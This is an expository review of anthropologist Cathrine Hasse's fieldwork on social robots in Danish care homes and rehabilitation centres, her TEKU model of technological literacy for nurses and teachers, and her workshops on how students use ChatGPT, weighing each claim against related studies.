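# Cathrine Hasse's ethnographic studies of robots and technology in nursing, elderly care and teaching

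## Who is Cathrine Hasse, and how does she study technology at work?

Cathrine Hasse (born 1956) is a Danish anthropologist who studies how people learn to work with new technology, mostly in hospitals, care homes and schools. She earned her degree in anthropology at the University of Copenhagen in 1994 and is now a professor at Aarhus University's Danish School of Education. Much of her research is about welfare technology, the Nordic name for devices and software that public institutions buy to support or save labour in care, health and education. Some of these devices are social robots, which interact with people through speech, gaze, touch or movement.

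Hasse studied physicists before she studied robots. For her doctorate she followed a group of young men and women through their first years as physics students, and she kept following them for more than six years, according to a biography at UC San Diego. One later project compared physics institutes in Denmark and Italy, and the next compared the ideas that people in five European countries held about the right and wrong ways to be a physicist. By then she was describing workplaces as settings that take in some people and things and exclude others, a description that fits a robot arriving at a nursing home about as well as a student arriving at a physics institute.

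Hasse sets out her theory mainly in two books. *An Anthropology of Learning* (2015) treats fieldwork itself as a way of learning. *Posthumanist Learning* (2020) uses robots and cyborgs to argue that humans are "ultra-social", meaning that they become what they are together. In *Mennesketeknologi* (2020), an essay for fellow anthropologists, she looks back on some fifteen years of robot fieldwork. She did much of it with others, including Lasse Blond, Maja Hojer Bruun and Signe Hanghøj, and it grew to include visits to more than twenty robotics laboratories for the European project REELER. Aarhus University's *Meet a SHAPE researcher* describes her more recent research on how university students use ChatGPT.

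Hasse calls Denmark a gold mine for this work because a fieldworker there can watch what staff do with a robot when nobody is running an experiment around it. In other countries, she writes in *Innovation i kulturøkologier* (2017), studies of social robots in public services often accompany trials that the robots' designers started, or come from researchers who mainly want to know about technical effects. Danish managers bought robots for ordinary use, chiefly, in her account, to show that their institutions were ready to innovate. The Finance Ministry also made money available, setting aside three billion kroner in 2009 for a fund that would invest in public-sector technology until 2015, as the journalist Peder Holm-Pedersen reported in the magazine *Asterisk* in 2011.

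She backs the contrast with a single study from 2014, so it is better read as an experienced researcher's impression than as a count. If Danish managers did buy robots to look innovative, that would also affect her own findings, because a Danish fieldworker will come across many robots that staff keep for show. Fieldwork might be very different at a hospital elsewhere that bought the same robots to cover a shortage of night staff.

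### Technucation

Most of Hasse's evidence on nurses and teachers comes from Technucation, a project she led from 2011 to 2015 with funding from the Danish Council for Strategic Research. Her partners included Roskilde University, the Danish Technological Institute and two university colleges, UCC and Metropol, which trained teachers and nurses. The aim was to find out what technological literacy these professions need. Hasse uses the term to mean the ability to use a technology and also to analyse how it affects relations, power and professional work.

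Between 2011 and 2014 the researchers visited 32 schools and hospital units, as Hasse reports in *Teknologiforståelse i et kulturperspektiv*. They held 149 interviews, one of them with two people, according to a note in her article *Technological literacy for teachers* (2017). About half were with teachers; the conference abstract *Technucation* (2013) reports 75 teacher interviews, along with field observations in ten schools. Hasse does not explain how the team chose the 32 sites or the people in them. This omission matters because a school that agrees to take part in a technology project may be unusually enthusiastic about technology or unusually frustrated with it.

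Observation was good for catching what staff would rather not report. Hasse told Holm-Pedersen about a nurse whose patient had wet the bed and could not get out of it. The usual procedure was to call porters and set up a mechanical hoist. The nurse was busy, so she fetched a black bin bag from the kitchen, worked the patient onto it, turned the patient to each side, and changed the sheets. Hasse said staff keep such workarounds quiet because they are not supposed to use them, and because anyone who criticizes the equipment risks being seen as old-fashioned.

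Interviews told the researchers about experiences they could not see by observing a class. One teacher described using a program that sorted pupils into groups. He had learned it thoroughly at home and worked on it with a colleague. He had set it to make groups of seven, but some pupils were ill that day, and when he changed the group size, the worksheet and its layout began to shift around on the big screen. He could hear the class getting restless, and he wanted to shut the program down and tell them to take out their books. An observer would have noted a glitch lasting a few minutes, but the teacher described a thoroughly unpleasant experience that could have put him off using the program again.

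The project also included a survey, reported in Teknologisk Institut's *Teknologiforståelse blandt lærer- og sygeplejerskestuderende* (2012). Lecturers handed out printed questionnaires in class, and 1,114 students filled them in. Of these, 475 were student teachers at UCC and 639 were student nurses at Metropol, respectively 63 and 85 per cent of the number the institute was aiming for. The student nurses reported almost never using telemedicine, either in class or on placement. Teknologisk Institut judged the answers representative of active students at the two colleges but warned against generalising them to the whole country. It also left parts of the project's definition of technological literacy out of the questionnaire because they were too qualitative for that format.

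Finally, the team ran "Living Labs", sessions in which lecturers and students at the colleges tried out teaching material. One prototype was a board game that used cases from the researchers' fieldwork and interviews in schools.

### Four terms

Hasse's central term is cultural ecology, by which she means a workplace seen as people, things, words and routines that adapt to one another and accept or expel newcomers. Earlier anthropologists such as Julian Steward used the phrase for how humans adapt to their natural surroundings, and they treated technology, if they mentioned it at all, as a tool for bending nature to human needs. For Hasse, people and their surroundings, including technology, adapt to each other. The teacher's program, for example, worked at his kitchen table, but in school it had to fit in with absent pupils, a worksheet, a big screen and a restless class, and it nearly lost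 its place to the books.

Friction arises where these things rub against each other. In *An Anthropology of Learning*, Hasse (2015) takes the word from the anthropologist Anna Tsing, who observes that a wheel turns only because it meets the road. Friction occurs when something people have learned to expect does not appear. This can cause trouble, but people may also learn something new from it. On the ward, friction between a slow hoist procedure and a nurse's hurry led to a new way of changing a bed.

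A culture marker is something whose presence signals a wider web of meanings. Hasse's classroom example is the interactive whiteboard, which marked a school as modern however teachers used it. Many Danish schools bought the boards as a self-evident step towards the school of the future, though hardly anyone had studied what they did for teaching. Hasse told Holm-Pedersen that she and her colleagues saw a few self-taught enthusiasts build interesting lessons around the boards, while many other teachers occasionally used them to draw on pictures, fetch things from the web and perhaps show some slides, so as not to seem behind the times.

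The last term, multistability, comes from the American philosopher Don Ihde and means that one technology becomes different things in different settings and uses. In ScienceNordic's *Technological illiteracy can hurt patients and schoolchildren*, Hasse pointed out that the iPads a teacher hands out as a tool for the lesson also give pupils a way onto Facebook. Ihde thinks a device's design still rules out most uses and favours some of the rest. An iPad can be used as a games console, for example, but not to lift a patient. Hasse adds an interest in what happens as a device passes from one group to another. Paro's Japanese engineer intended the robot seal to calm people with dementia, while Danish politicians and managers saw it as a piece of innovation.

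These terms are useful for describing what happens but much less useful for predicting it, because the idea of a cultural ecology is confirmed equally well whether people accept a robot or reject it. Hasse would probably not mind this criticism, since she says explicitly that she offers no formal model or grand theory.

### Learning with the body, and with other people

Hasse argues that learning a technology is a collective and bodily process, and not only an individual skill. She illustrates this with a story from her own memory rather than her fieldwork. When she started as a consultant at a teachers' union, her boss told her that everyone was equal, and the staff directory gave the same impression. On her second day she took a salad to the canteen and sat down on one of many identical black chairs. Her new colleagues came in, smiled, and sat at the other end of the room. Then one of them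 waved her over, and a secretary explained that she had taken the seat where the head of the organisation normally ate.

The directory contained nothing about this. Hasse learned it by being in the wrong place and noticing where other people placed themselves. She argues that after enough such episodes, the body learns what to expect, and a newcomer steers around the chair without thinking. Newcomers form expectations about a hoist or a whiteboard in the same way, and staff who handle the same equipment together come to see it similarly. Hasse builds here on Lev Vygotsky, the Soviet psychologist who held that people think and act using tools and signs they take over from others. From Ihde she takes the point that people perceive the world through their bodies and the tools they use.

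Hasse objects that the American educators who wrote influential school standards for technological literacy simply assumed that it consists of individual skills. Her counterexample is the teacher with the grouping program, who had the skill but was not helped by it when the program broke down. She suggests that he could have made the breakdown part of the lesson, pressed the designers for a repair, asked the school's buyers for something better, or decided with colleagues whether the program was worth the time.

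I̶t is possible to tell that story the other way.

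## What happens when a social robot enters a care home or rehabilitation centre?

Hasse's 2017 article on innovation focuses mainly on Silbot, a robot that the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) developed. Remote operators first used it to teach English in South Korean primary schools. KIST later reprogrammed it to lead memory and arithmetic games for older people, hoping to prevent or slow dementia. It also showed the robot to health officials in Denmark and Finland. Blond (2019), in *Studying robots outside the lab*, describes the model that reached Aarhus in 2011 as an egg on three wheels, about as tall as a six-year-old, with a cartoonish face and penguin-like flippers.

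A training session lasted 90 minutes. The participants sat at small tables facing Silbot and entered their answers on tablets. The robot drove around on a checkered floor, explained the rules, asked questions and hurried people along. In one game it drove a route across the squares, and the players then had to walk it from memory. Mero, a talking head on a movable neck, stood behind Silbot. An occupational therapist went from table to table to help, and someone else ran the system from a computer.

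Hasse reports on a Danish municipal rehabilitation centre where 32 people trained with Silbot in groups of eight. One employee found the robot's comments rather silly and said it would repeat the same thing four or five times. A participant said it was a matter of luck whether its replies made sense. Some participants told it to shut up. But an employee called Henny noticed that others blushed when Silbot stopped in front of them, blinked and smiled, and that they asked it why it was looking at them like that. She said they knew perfectly well that it was a machine, and there was still some kind of connection. Hasse describes this with Ihde's term "quasi-other", which means a thing that people treat to some extent as another being.

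At first, Silbot's lines were a word-for-word translation from Korean, and it scolded people who answered wrongly. Staff spent a lot of time rewriting the script so that the robot would praise participants instead of asking whether they couldn't do better. One of them attributed the harsh tone to Korean culture, where, she said, there is a winner and a loser. That sounds like a stereotype, but the games were competitive. When Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2015), in *Structural Brain Changes after Traditional and Robot-Assisted Multi-Domain Cognitive Training*, tested the same two robots in Seoul, the sessions included announcements of the winners of the day and month.

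Staff also changed their working day. One employee, Vigga, came in earlier and earlier to prepare the lesson, test the system and make coffee, because she wanted people to feel welcome. She doubted the centre would have got the results it did if she hadn't.

The centre stopped using Mero. According to another employee, the robot's neck failed because the motor that held up its heavy head was too weak, and the centre moved its exercises to Silbot. Hasse contrasts the two robots, saying that Silbot found a place in the centre's cultural ecology and Mero did not. The employee's account suggests a more mundane explanation, since goodwill towards Mero would not have fixed a weak motor. Hasse also says that Mero came from Japan, which looks like a mistake, since Blond calls both robots Korean and a KIST researcher was among those who tested them together in Seoul.

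### Why Silbot stayed

Hasse calls Silbot a "Triple Helix" innovation. Henry Etzkowitz and Loet Leydesdorff introduced the Triple Helix as a model of how industry, universities and government work together on new technology while industry pursues profit, universities pursue new ideas and government pursues public control. In Hasse's account, these partners develop a robot, often with state money, to find out what is technically possible and to sell it later, without starting from something a care worker needs. A municipal manager who bought welfare technology told the researchers that in the Japanese and Korean projects he had joined, the engineers made a device because they could and had only a theoretical idea of what people might do with it.

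Hasse contrasts this with innovation that grows out of practice, meaning the changes people make all the time to keep their work going. Borrowing an image from the anthropologists Tim Ingold and Elizabeth Hallam, she writes that funders hope for innovation that runs like a metronome, with fixed steps and a predictable result, whereas everyday work has a rhythm that people keep only by constantly adjusting it. The rewritten script and Vigga's early mornings are innovations of this second kind, and Hasse concludes that they made Silbot usable. She also concludes that staff made this effort partly because the robot was a culture marker. Managers saw it as innovative regardless of what it could do, so employees could not simply throw it out.

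The first conclusion has good support from Blond, who followed Silbot for two years. He sat in on training sessions in 2015 and 2016 and interviewed seven people in Aarhus, some of them several times, and six more in Helsinki. Only eight of the sixteen games worked when the robots arrived. Strong sunlight confused Silbot's sensors, and a motion sensor set for the average Korean missed some movements of the taller Danes. One puzzle gave players ten seconds to put sixteen pieces together. The robot's Danish was odd, and it sometimes asked participants whether they were murdering themselves when it should have asked whether they were enjoying themselves. The first Danish instructor told her successors, "You are the ones who must be pedagogical". Instructors repeated what the robot said, explained the rules on a blackboard, let people continue a puzzle after time had run out, and made jokes when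 the robot was rude.

The project manager in Aarhus told Blond that the robot was fully functional and no longer needed constant adjustment, but during his fieldwork the newer model drove off its floor and crashed into the table in front of him, and the instructor had to run over and grab it. Interviews alone would have given a more favourable picture. Hasse co-supervised Blond's doctorate, as Aarhus University's *PhD Defence Lasse Blond* (2019) records, so his work is not an independent check on hers.

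The idea that Silbot stayed as a culture marker is harder to test. Aarhus bought three of the robots, while Helsinki tried them at about the same time and dropped them because the project team considered them unnecessary, underdeveloped and too expensive. If culture markers explain the difference, managers in Helsinki must have cared less about looking innovative, and Hasse does not try to show this in her article. Blond's findings also point to more ordinary motives. KIST built a new version to meet Danish requirements, and Aarhus bought the copyright to the robot and its games. Aarhus also repeatedly discussed selling the robot in the rest of Europe, although the law does not allow a municipality to sell such products. People who have put that much work and money into a machine have reasons to keep it that have little to do with looking innovative.

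### Did the training work?

Two Korean trials tested whether Silbot benefited participants, which Hasse had not set out to measure. In one, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 85 healthy people aged 60 or over to three groups. Twenty-four trained with Silbot and Mero, 24 did similar exercises with a human instructor, mostly on paper, and 37 had no training. Those who trained met in groups of eight, as in Denmark, but far more often, for 90 minutes a day, five days a week, over twelve weeks.

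Brain scans showed that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, thinned less in people who trained than in people who did not. On average, thinning did not differ between the robot group and the human-led group, though the robot group showed less in a few areas, chiefly the anterior cingulate cortex, which plays a part in motivation and attention. On the cognitive tests, the robot group did not do better than the human-led group on any measure, and it improved less on two, visual memory and a general score. One author was a KIST researcher, so prejudice against robots is unlikely to explain these results.

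A later trial had results more favourable to Silbot. Park, Jung and Lee (2021), in *The Humanoid Robot Sil-Bot in a Cognitive Training Program*, analysed data from 135 people with memory complaints or mild cognitive impairment, 45 in each group. The training took place twice a week for six weeks.

| Average score | Robot-assisted training | Training without a robot | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
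| Cognitive screening test (0–30, higher is better) | 25.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 26.3 | 25.8 → 26.0 |
| Depression scale (0–15, lower is better) | 4.3 → 3.0 | 3.8 → 4.7 | 4.9 → 4.7 |
| Longer battery of memory and language tests (higher is better) | 67.8 → 71.6 | 64.5 → 69.0 | 64.9 → 66.0 |

Only the robot group improved significantly on the screening test and the depression scale. Its gain on the screening test is less impressive than it looks, because it started lowest and all three groups finished within a point of each other. On the longer set of tests, both kinds of training helped, and people who trained without a robot gained slightly more. Park and colleagues suggest that depression fell because the robot sessions were more fun, with favourite songs and a game of catching money as it fell down a screen, at a time when the pandemic had cut people off from each other.

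In both trials, the robot came with tablets and instant individual feedback, and a trained person chose the exercises and repeated the instructions. The trials and the Danish fieldwork both indicate that Silbot needs staff. Neither trial included a group that had the tablets, the feedback and the trained person but no robot, so we can't tell from them how much Silbot itself contributed.

Published trials may also leave out much of what Hasse and Blond saw. *Ageing society and the challenge for social robotics*, a systematic review of robots for people with mild cognitive impairment, found that none of the studies of cognitive training described the robots' programme in detail, so readers would be unlikely to learn if someone had spent weeks making the robot polite.

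### Paro and the robot cats and dogs

Paro is a robot seal that moves and makes noises when people touch it or speak near it. More than 400 Danish nursing homes bought one in the late 2000s, but by 2018 most were reportedly unused (Felding, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *The Woman with the Dog*). Simone Felding spent five months, from September 2021, in a Danish nursing home with about sixty residents, all with dementia. The home had acquired two Paros in 2007. One had gone through a washing machine after a resident spilled cocoa on it, and the other sat in a locked office and would not turn on.

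The municipality had recently supplied cheaper robot cats and dogs as well. A robot dog cost about 2,500 kroner in 2023, compared with 48,500 for a Paro. Felding could not find the cats and dogs either, until experienced staff helped her look and they turned up in residents' closets, an attic storeroom and a locked office. After eleven days in which she saw robots play no part in daily life, she began carrying them around herself. Residents and staff started calling her the cat lady, or the woman with the dog.

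Staff were mostly curious about the robots and willing to use them, but they had very little time. The pandemic and a recent nurses' strike had made the shortage worse, so it might have been less severe in another year. Staff also asked Felding to lock the robots away at the end of the day, apparently because they remembered what had happened to the Paro. People then forgot about the robots. When Felding told two employees that the robots did not work unless someone helped residents to use them, both were visibly disappointed, and one said that saving staff time "was kind of the whole point".

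This agrees with Hasse about how much human work a robot needs. Felding and colleagues cite similar findings from a French nursing home, where Martin Chevallier described the invisible work staff did so that residents could interact with Paro. But it fits less well with the idea that robots survive as culture markers, because a robot in a locked office signals little to anyone. Perhaps the signal matters most at purchase and fades when the next device arrives. Felding and colleagues also knew of no humanoid robot still in use in a Danish nursing home by 2024.

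Felding's study cannot establish whether Paro calms people with dementia, which would require controlled trials. It also does not show what residents would have done with the robot cats and dogs on their own, because Felding was holding the robot or sitting beside it in most of the encounters she describes.

### Does a robot become more of a person or more of a machine?

People in all these places talked to robots, and Hasse has argued with the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh about the effects of such talk. In *You, Robot* (2011), Coeckelbergh argued that the words people use to describe robots also help to shape their relationship with them. People stop regarding the robot as a machine and start to speak of it in personal terms, calling it "he" or "she" instead of "it".

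Hasse (2022), in *Language and Robots*, replied to Coeckelbergh that in Danish care homes and rehabilitation centres the change goes the other way. People first meet robots in films and in makers' videos that show the machines at their best, so they expect something they can talk to and at first treat the robot that way. After a while they find its talk empty, lose interest, and come to see it as a machine that runs on sensors and wires. Hasse adds that Coeckelbergh relied on studies from the mid-2000s, when humanoid robots were still a novelty.

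Hasse draws on Vygotsky, who held that words connect to thoughts only indirectly, through meanings that people form together and that keep changing with what they do. On this view, a care worker who has spent a month restarting Silbot means something different by the word "robot" than before.

Hasse illustrates this with drawings by Danish schoolchildren. In 2015 and 2016 she and her colleagues visited several schools, handed out the same pens and paper, and asked the children to draw one or more robots doing something, perhaps together with others. Most children drew lifelike companions that could talk, dance and watch films, and they borrowed from *Star Wars* and *Wall-E*. One group drew much more machine-like robots. The researchers learned in interviews that these children had, for example, built robots at a school event or had a brother who built them.

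The drawings show that children with hands-on experience picture robots differently, but not that the experience caused the difference. Children who already thought of robots as machines may have been the ones who wanted to build them. Asking the same children to draw a robot before and after the school event would have been more convincing.

Hasse mentions a counterexample from her own research, an old woman with dementia who talked to Paro for a whole night. She treats it as an exception, but it may show a limit of her argument. Her account is about learning, and a person who cannot remember yesterday's encounter with the robot seal has little chance to learn from it that the seal is a machine. The people Paro is intended for may therefore be among those least likely to go through the process she describes.

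Felding saw residents go back and forth between treating the robots as living animals and as objects, often within minutes. A resident called Petra asked whether the robot dog needed a diaper and whether it had fallen asleep, then remarked that there must be something stiff inside "that doll". Another resident, Hanne, was allergic to cats. She laughed when Felding told her that the robot cat had batteries and agreed to hold it, then yelled that it itched. Similarly, in Hasse's own material on Silbot, participants blushed even though they knew it was a machine.

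In *Response*, Coeckelbergh (2022) agreed that his examples needed updating, that practical experience shapes how people think of robots, and that he had left out how their talk changes over weeks and months. He suggested studying how people speak about a voice assistant such as Alexa after living with it for some time. But he did not accept that he and Hasse were describing opposite processes. He argued that if people come to a robot with stories in their heads, language has already shaped what they see, which was his original point. He called the question of whether language or experience comes first a chicken-and-egg problem.

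This is a fair answer to the philosophical question, but it leaves open the factual question of whether people who live with a robot for months come to speak to it more or less as a person. Researchers could find out by recording the same people over time and counting how often they call the robot "it", "he" or "she". Hasse cites a decade of Danish fieldwork for her answer, but her article contains no such count.

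Coeckelbergh also argues that someone who takes the robot seal Paro for a real animal is deceived, even though she really is stroking something that makes the sounds of a baby seal. He places the responsibility on the people who designed the robot and who take part in the performance. Felding faced this problem in practice. She did not want to trick Hanne into believing that the cat was real, and another resident, who took a robot for Felding's pet, got angry at hearing that it had no name.

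### Robots that can hold a conversation

Hasse writes that the only robots people keep talking to for long are "Wizard of Oz" robots, which a hidden person operates, but this claim has dated quickly. The Telenoid is one of these robots, a pale, almost ghostly figure with stumps for arms. The Japanese engineer Hiroshi Ishiguro built it to find out whether everyone could love a robot without nationality, sex or class. The anthropologist Christina Leeson followed robots like this from Japan into Danish healthcare for her 2017 thesis. In *Humanoid Robots for Health and Welfare*, Strandbech (2018) studied how people with severe dementia interacted with the Telenoid, and concluded from a review of the field that research needed to move beyond pilot studies.

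Someone who chats with a Telenoid is talking to a human operator. Hasse's article came out some months before ChatGPT, and the alternative she had in mind was a robot like Silbot, with a fixed script and replies that often missed the point. A robot that runs on a large language model can respond to what a person tells it without a human operator. Her claim therefore holds at most for robots with scripted speech, and so does her explanation that people lose interest because robots cannot communicate as humans do.

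Older people may still stop talking to the new robots within a year. Much of what went wrong with Silbot and Paro had nothing to do with conversation, and a language model would not have stopped Silbot from driving into Blond's table. People may also tire of a fluent machine because, for example, it has no life of its own to talk about. A short trial would not show whether they keep talking to it. Blond criticises a well-known model of how households adopt robots because it predicts routine use after two to six months, whereas Silbot took more than five years to reach that stage. If a study of a talking robot lasted only six weeks, as the second Korean trial did, it could easily end before people got bored.

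## What do nurses and teachers need to understand about technology?

For three months, staff at a Danish regional hospital examined patients' intestines with dirty endoscopes, the flexible tubes used to look inside the body. The machine that cleaned them had a fault, but its display showed that they were clean. After a nurse noticed that something was wrong, the hospital tested all the affected patients for HIV, and every test came back negative.

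Hasse told ScienceNordic that this was a classic example of what happens when nobody trains staff to use technology. If the nurses had understood the machine properly, she said, they would have known that a computer is not always right. But nurses can't see bacteria on a tube, and the machine was a bad one because it showed success when it had failed. A better understanding could have helped mainly by leading them to ask how the machine detects that an endoscope is clean and whether anyone tests this separately, though the hospital would still have had to arrange the test.

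The Technucation researchers concluded from interviews and observations in schools and hospitals that nurses and teachers generally knew how to operate their devices but had not learned to judge what the devices did for their professional work. Hasse added that many staff were passive when technology malfunctioned, which fits less well with the project's survey of student teachers and student nurses. When Teknologisk Institut asked the students what they did if technology failed on placement, only 3 or 4 per cent said they did nothing. 62 per cent of student teachers said they tried to fix it themselves, and 82 per cent of student nurses said they looked for a solution with a colleague.

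People may describe themselves as more active than they are. But the survey also asked about technology that visibly fails, and almost everyone reacts to a frozen screen. The cleaning machine seemed to be working, so a nurse would need a reason to doubt it.

In schools, problems often began when the technology was bought. Hasse said some local authorities bought interactive whiteboards and others bought iPads without first discussing with teachers how this would affect lessons. She thought the whiteboards were excellent for group projects, but many teachers used them for little more than pictures and slides. The iPads could make a class restless. In her article on technological literacy, Hasse adds that they give pupils access to many games, which can change what the pupils want. This is a problem for the view that technology is a tool for meeting needs people already have.

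New graduates described a technology shock. They had trained to work with people and were surprised to find technology everywhere in their new jobs, with no way to opt out. The survey suggests why confident students might still get this shock. About 60 per cent of both student teachers and student nurses rated their ability to use new technology in their future profession as good or very good, but 45 per cent of the student teachers said their training had taught them little or nothing about dealing with bullying and misuse on phones and social media. Among the student nurses, about 70 per cent felt confident using new technology to prepare for class, but only 41 per cent in patient care.

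Students who had been on placements with more new technology rated their skills higher. Half of the student nurses also said that trying a device out with patients was one of the ways they learned best, but small mistakes on a ward can do serious harm.

### The American standards and the TEKU model

Hasse developed her own account of technological literacy partly by arguing with the International Technology Education Association (ITEA), an American organisation that published school standards in 2000. Hundreds of people from schools and from science and engineering departments contributed to the standards. The 20 standards fall into five groups, which cover the nature of technology, technology and society, design, practical abilities, and the designed world. As Hasse notes in *Technological literacy for teachers*, ITEA defined technological literacy as the ability to "use, manage, assess,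 and understand technology".

Hasse objects that the standards treat literacy as an individual skill, and she also objects to their use of the word "we". According to ITEA, we use technology to shape nature so that it meets our needs. Hasse says this "we" refers to the people who make technology. Nurses and teachers usually encounter a device after other people have designed and bought it. ITEA's sample exercises involve navigation, product design and laboratory problems, which would probably be more useful to a future engineer than to a teacher whose municipality has just supplied iPads.

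The standards do cover society, and Hasse acknowledges that they encourage critical thinking, but she complains that they give very few instructions for learning it. Technucation's survey had a similar problem. It covered only part of the project's own definition and borrowed some of its categories from two American writers on technological literacy, Elsa Garmire and Greg Pearson. The parts of literacy that Hasse cares about most may be harder to teach and test than the parts ITEA emphasised.

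Her alternative is the TEKU model, or TECS in English, which has four parts:

- Technology: practical skill in handling the device.
- Engaged relationships: the ability to analyse how the device changes relations between the people who work with it and around it.
- Complex pathways: the ability to analyse how decisions and power shape the route by which a technology arrives and takes effect.
- Shifts in professional identity: the ability to analyse how technology changes a profession over the long term.

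Hasse illustrates how power can be built into design with a well-known example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. He described bridges too low for buses to pass under, which kept the buses' poor, often Black, passengers out of white areas. Later scholars have disputed this history, but the example shows the type of question Hasse wants professionals to ask, namely whom a technology is for. She intends the model as a diagram that reminds people to look at a device from several sides.

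The teacher whose grouping program failed in class had most of the practical skill that the T in the model requires, but he had not practised using it in front of restless pupils. In the classroom, the program affected his relationship with them. One way to repair that relationship would have been to make the fault part of the lesson, as Hasse suggests.

People had designed and bought the program before it reached the teacher, which is why Hasse's advice extends to designers and buyers. Finally, the program affected what his job consisted of. Hasse is referring to the time teachers lose to technical trouble, but teachers may also lose practice at some of their work. Dividing a class into groups, for example, usually requires judging who works well with whom, and a teacher who leaves this to a program may do less of it.

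A simpler explanation for what went wrong is that the teacher needed more of the skill that ITEA wanted to teach. If he had tried changing the group size at home, he might have discovered the fault, and the lesson might have gone well. Hasse could rightly reply that nobody can rehearse everything that may happen in a classroom. But three of the four parts of her model concern analysis, and a teacher facing a noisy class first needs to know how to operate the technology.

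### Professional identity

A shift in professional identity is a lasting change in what members of a profession do, what they know and what others trust them with. The endoscopes are an example from nursing. A nurse who cleans an endoscope by hand can vouch for it herself. When a machine cleans it, she can only report what the display shows, but the patient still relies on her and she is as responsible as before.

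Pupils may know more about a device than their teacher does. In the survey, 52 per cent of student teachers said they would ask pupils to help solve a technical problem on placement, whereas 2 per cent of student nurses would involve patients. Asking pupils for help can improve a lesson, but it also changes the teacher's position as the expert in the room. Thirty-six per cent of the student teachers said their training had taught them little or nothing about changes in the teacher's roles, including the role of subject authority. A quarter of the student nurses said the same about changes in professional authority and the division of work.

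These figures measure how well prepared students felt and don't show that anyone's professional identity had shifted. To show such a shift, researchers would have to follow the same nurses and teachers for much longer than Technucation's fieldwork lasted.

### Does it help to teach the model?

Hasse reports that using the model in teacher training has a documentable effect in giving future teachers a less instrumental relationship to technology. She cites an evaluation that Teknologisk Institut published in 2015 but gives neither its design nor its numbers, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or whom the evaluators compared. The institute had planned from the start to use its 2012 survey as a basis for measuring effects.

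Danish nursing educators still use the TEKU model. Schauman, Skriver and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing nursing students for technology-driven healthcare*, describe a workshop for nursing students on clinical placement. The students used TEKU to discuss everyday technologies in nursing care, then used another model to work on cases about future ones, such as AI and remote monitoring. Afterwards, 112 students filled in a questionnaire.

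Of the 82 students who rated their technological literacy, 62 per cent reported a high or very high understanding. Most students also said that the workshop had improved their clinical decisions about new technologies, although 54 per cent said the improvement was moderate. Schauman and colleagues conclude that the approach is effective, but their design can't establish this because they did not question the students beforehand and had no comparison group. In addition, 77 per cent of the students had already had some teaching in technological literacy. In 2012, 61 per cent of student nurses already rated their skills with new technology as good or very good. The two questions differ, so this doesn't show that the workshop failed, but it does show that a majority of nursing students may rate their skills as good without it.

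More encouragingly, the students commented that reflection and group work on cases helped them think critically about technology, which is roughly how Hasse wants people to learn about it.

### What is education, according to ChatGPT?

Chatbots let Hasse and her colleagues study the problem among their own students. In *ChatGPT med Relationel Sokratisk Uvidenhed*, Hasse, Bruun and Knaap (2025) describe two day-long workshops they held in May and June 2023 for master's students in educational anthropology. They write that eleven students and one teacher took part, but their figures for the separate workshops add up to ten students and one teacher.

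The researchers asked all the participants, "What is education?" The participants first had five minutes to write an answer of about five lines without aids. Half of them then spent 30 minutes developing their answer with ChatGPT-3.5, while the other half used a three-page text from their field. After writing a revised answer, the groups swapped, and everyone wrote a final answer of about half a page. The researchers collected the texts and nearly 100 pages of chat history, and they interviewed the participants in groups on the same day.

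In their first answers, seven of the eleven participants wrote about education as *dannelse*, the Danish counterpart of the German *Bildung*. It means forming a whole person, socially and culturally, as well as acquiring skills. None of ChatGPT's first answers mentioned *dannelse*. One described education as a way of preparing individuals to function in society and the labour market.

Some participants resisted this. A student whom the researchers call Thulla told the chatbot that she was not interested in adapting to a changing labour market, and she kept asking about education in her own broader sense. Others went along with the chatbot. Lydia's final text used a distinction between formal and informal teaching from her chat and adopted the chatbot's diplomatic style, saying that education "can have many different purposes". She said afterwards that ChatGPT had sent her off on tangents.

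Five of the participants who wrote about *dannelse* had trained as teachers, and *dannelse* is one of the aims of the Danish school system. Hasse and colleagues conclude that these students could challenge the chatbot because of what they had learned earlier. Students without such a background were more inclined to adopt the chatbot's focus on the labour market. The short text also had an influence, since participants who read it first used it to write their prompts.

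The researchers develop this into the idea of Relational Socratic Ignorance. According to Plato, Socrates considered himself wiser than another man only because he did not think he knew what he did not know. Hasse and colleagues add that such ignorance is always relative to a framework. There are countless things a student doesn't know about education, and she learns through her discipline which of them are worth asking about. The framework varies from place to place. Hasse found in earlier research that Danish physics programmes gave much more attention to Niels Bohr than Italian ones did. A student who understands which questions matter in her discipline can ask a chatbot a useful question and tell whether the answer is relevant. The researchers want teachers to explain this framework much more explicitly than before.

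This is sensible advice, but the workshops are thin evidence for it. The Danish word for education, *uddannelse*, contains *dannelse*, so a Dane may connect the two without any training as a teacher. The participants also knew which degree they were studying for, whereas ChatGPT often received only the question. The researchers deliberately left the context unstated to see what framework people would bring to the question. A student could have supplied the context in one sentence, and it would have been interesting to see how much the answer changed. But when participants did ask about *dannelse*, the replies still missed the idea of the formed person, so the lack of context was not the only problem.

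It is also unclear whether the students who resisted learned more. Kirsten, who had trained as a teacher, said that her first and last answers were very similar. One can describe this as holding on to a framework or as ending the day with the opinion she started with. Her framework also came from teaching, not from anthropology, which she was now supposed to be learning. Hasse and colleagues partly concede this when they write that repeated attempts to make ChatGPT discuss *dannelse* may have kept students from asking deeper questions.

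Newer models have replaced ChatGPT-3.5, so what it left out in 2023 is little guide to what chatbots leave out now. The researchers argue that even if a model had learned from more Danish text, teachers would still have to explain their discipline's framework, because disciplines differ. That may be right, but their experiment does not test it. The experiment also does not support their claim that ChatGPT cannot take over the teacher's role, since nobody in the workshops tried to use it as a tutor. The finding most likely to last is that people who already know a subject ask different questions and accept different answers, which a better model would not obviously change. In Aarhus University's profile of her, Hasse says that the group plans larger studies across several subjects. She also warns that chatbots may increase inequality between students, because those who already know more can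 get more out of them.

### Reading and writing with a chatbot

Bruun, Krause-Jensen and Hasse (2025), in *Skrivning, læsning, tekst og refleksiv tænkning med generativ AI*, also looked at what students on the same master's programme did during an ordinary year, outside a workshop where researchers set the task. Bruun and Krause-Jensen, who taught the students, held two focus groups of six students, one in September 2023 and one in June 2024, and nine students sent in extracts from their chats.

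The students used chatbots to translate difficult passages, explain concepts, shorten their own writing and search for literature. One of them wanted to find texts on Judith Butler's theory of performativity but didn't know the English term, so she asked ChatGPT. When her teacher asked whether she could have done this at the library, she said she could have, but she didn't know how. All the students had taken a library course in searching for literature, which they described as short.

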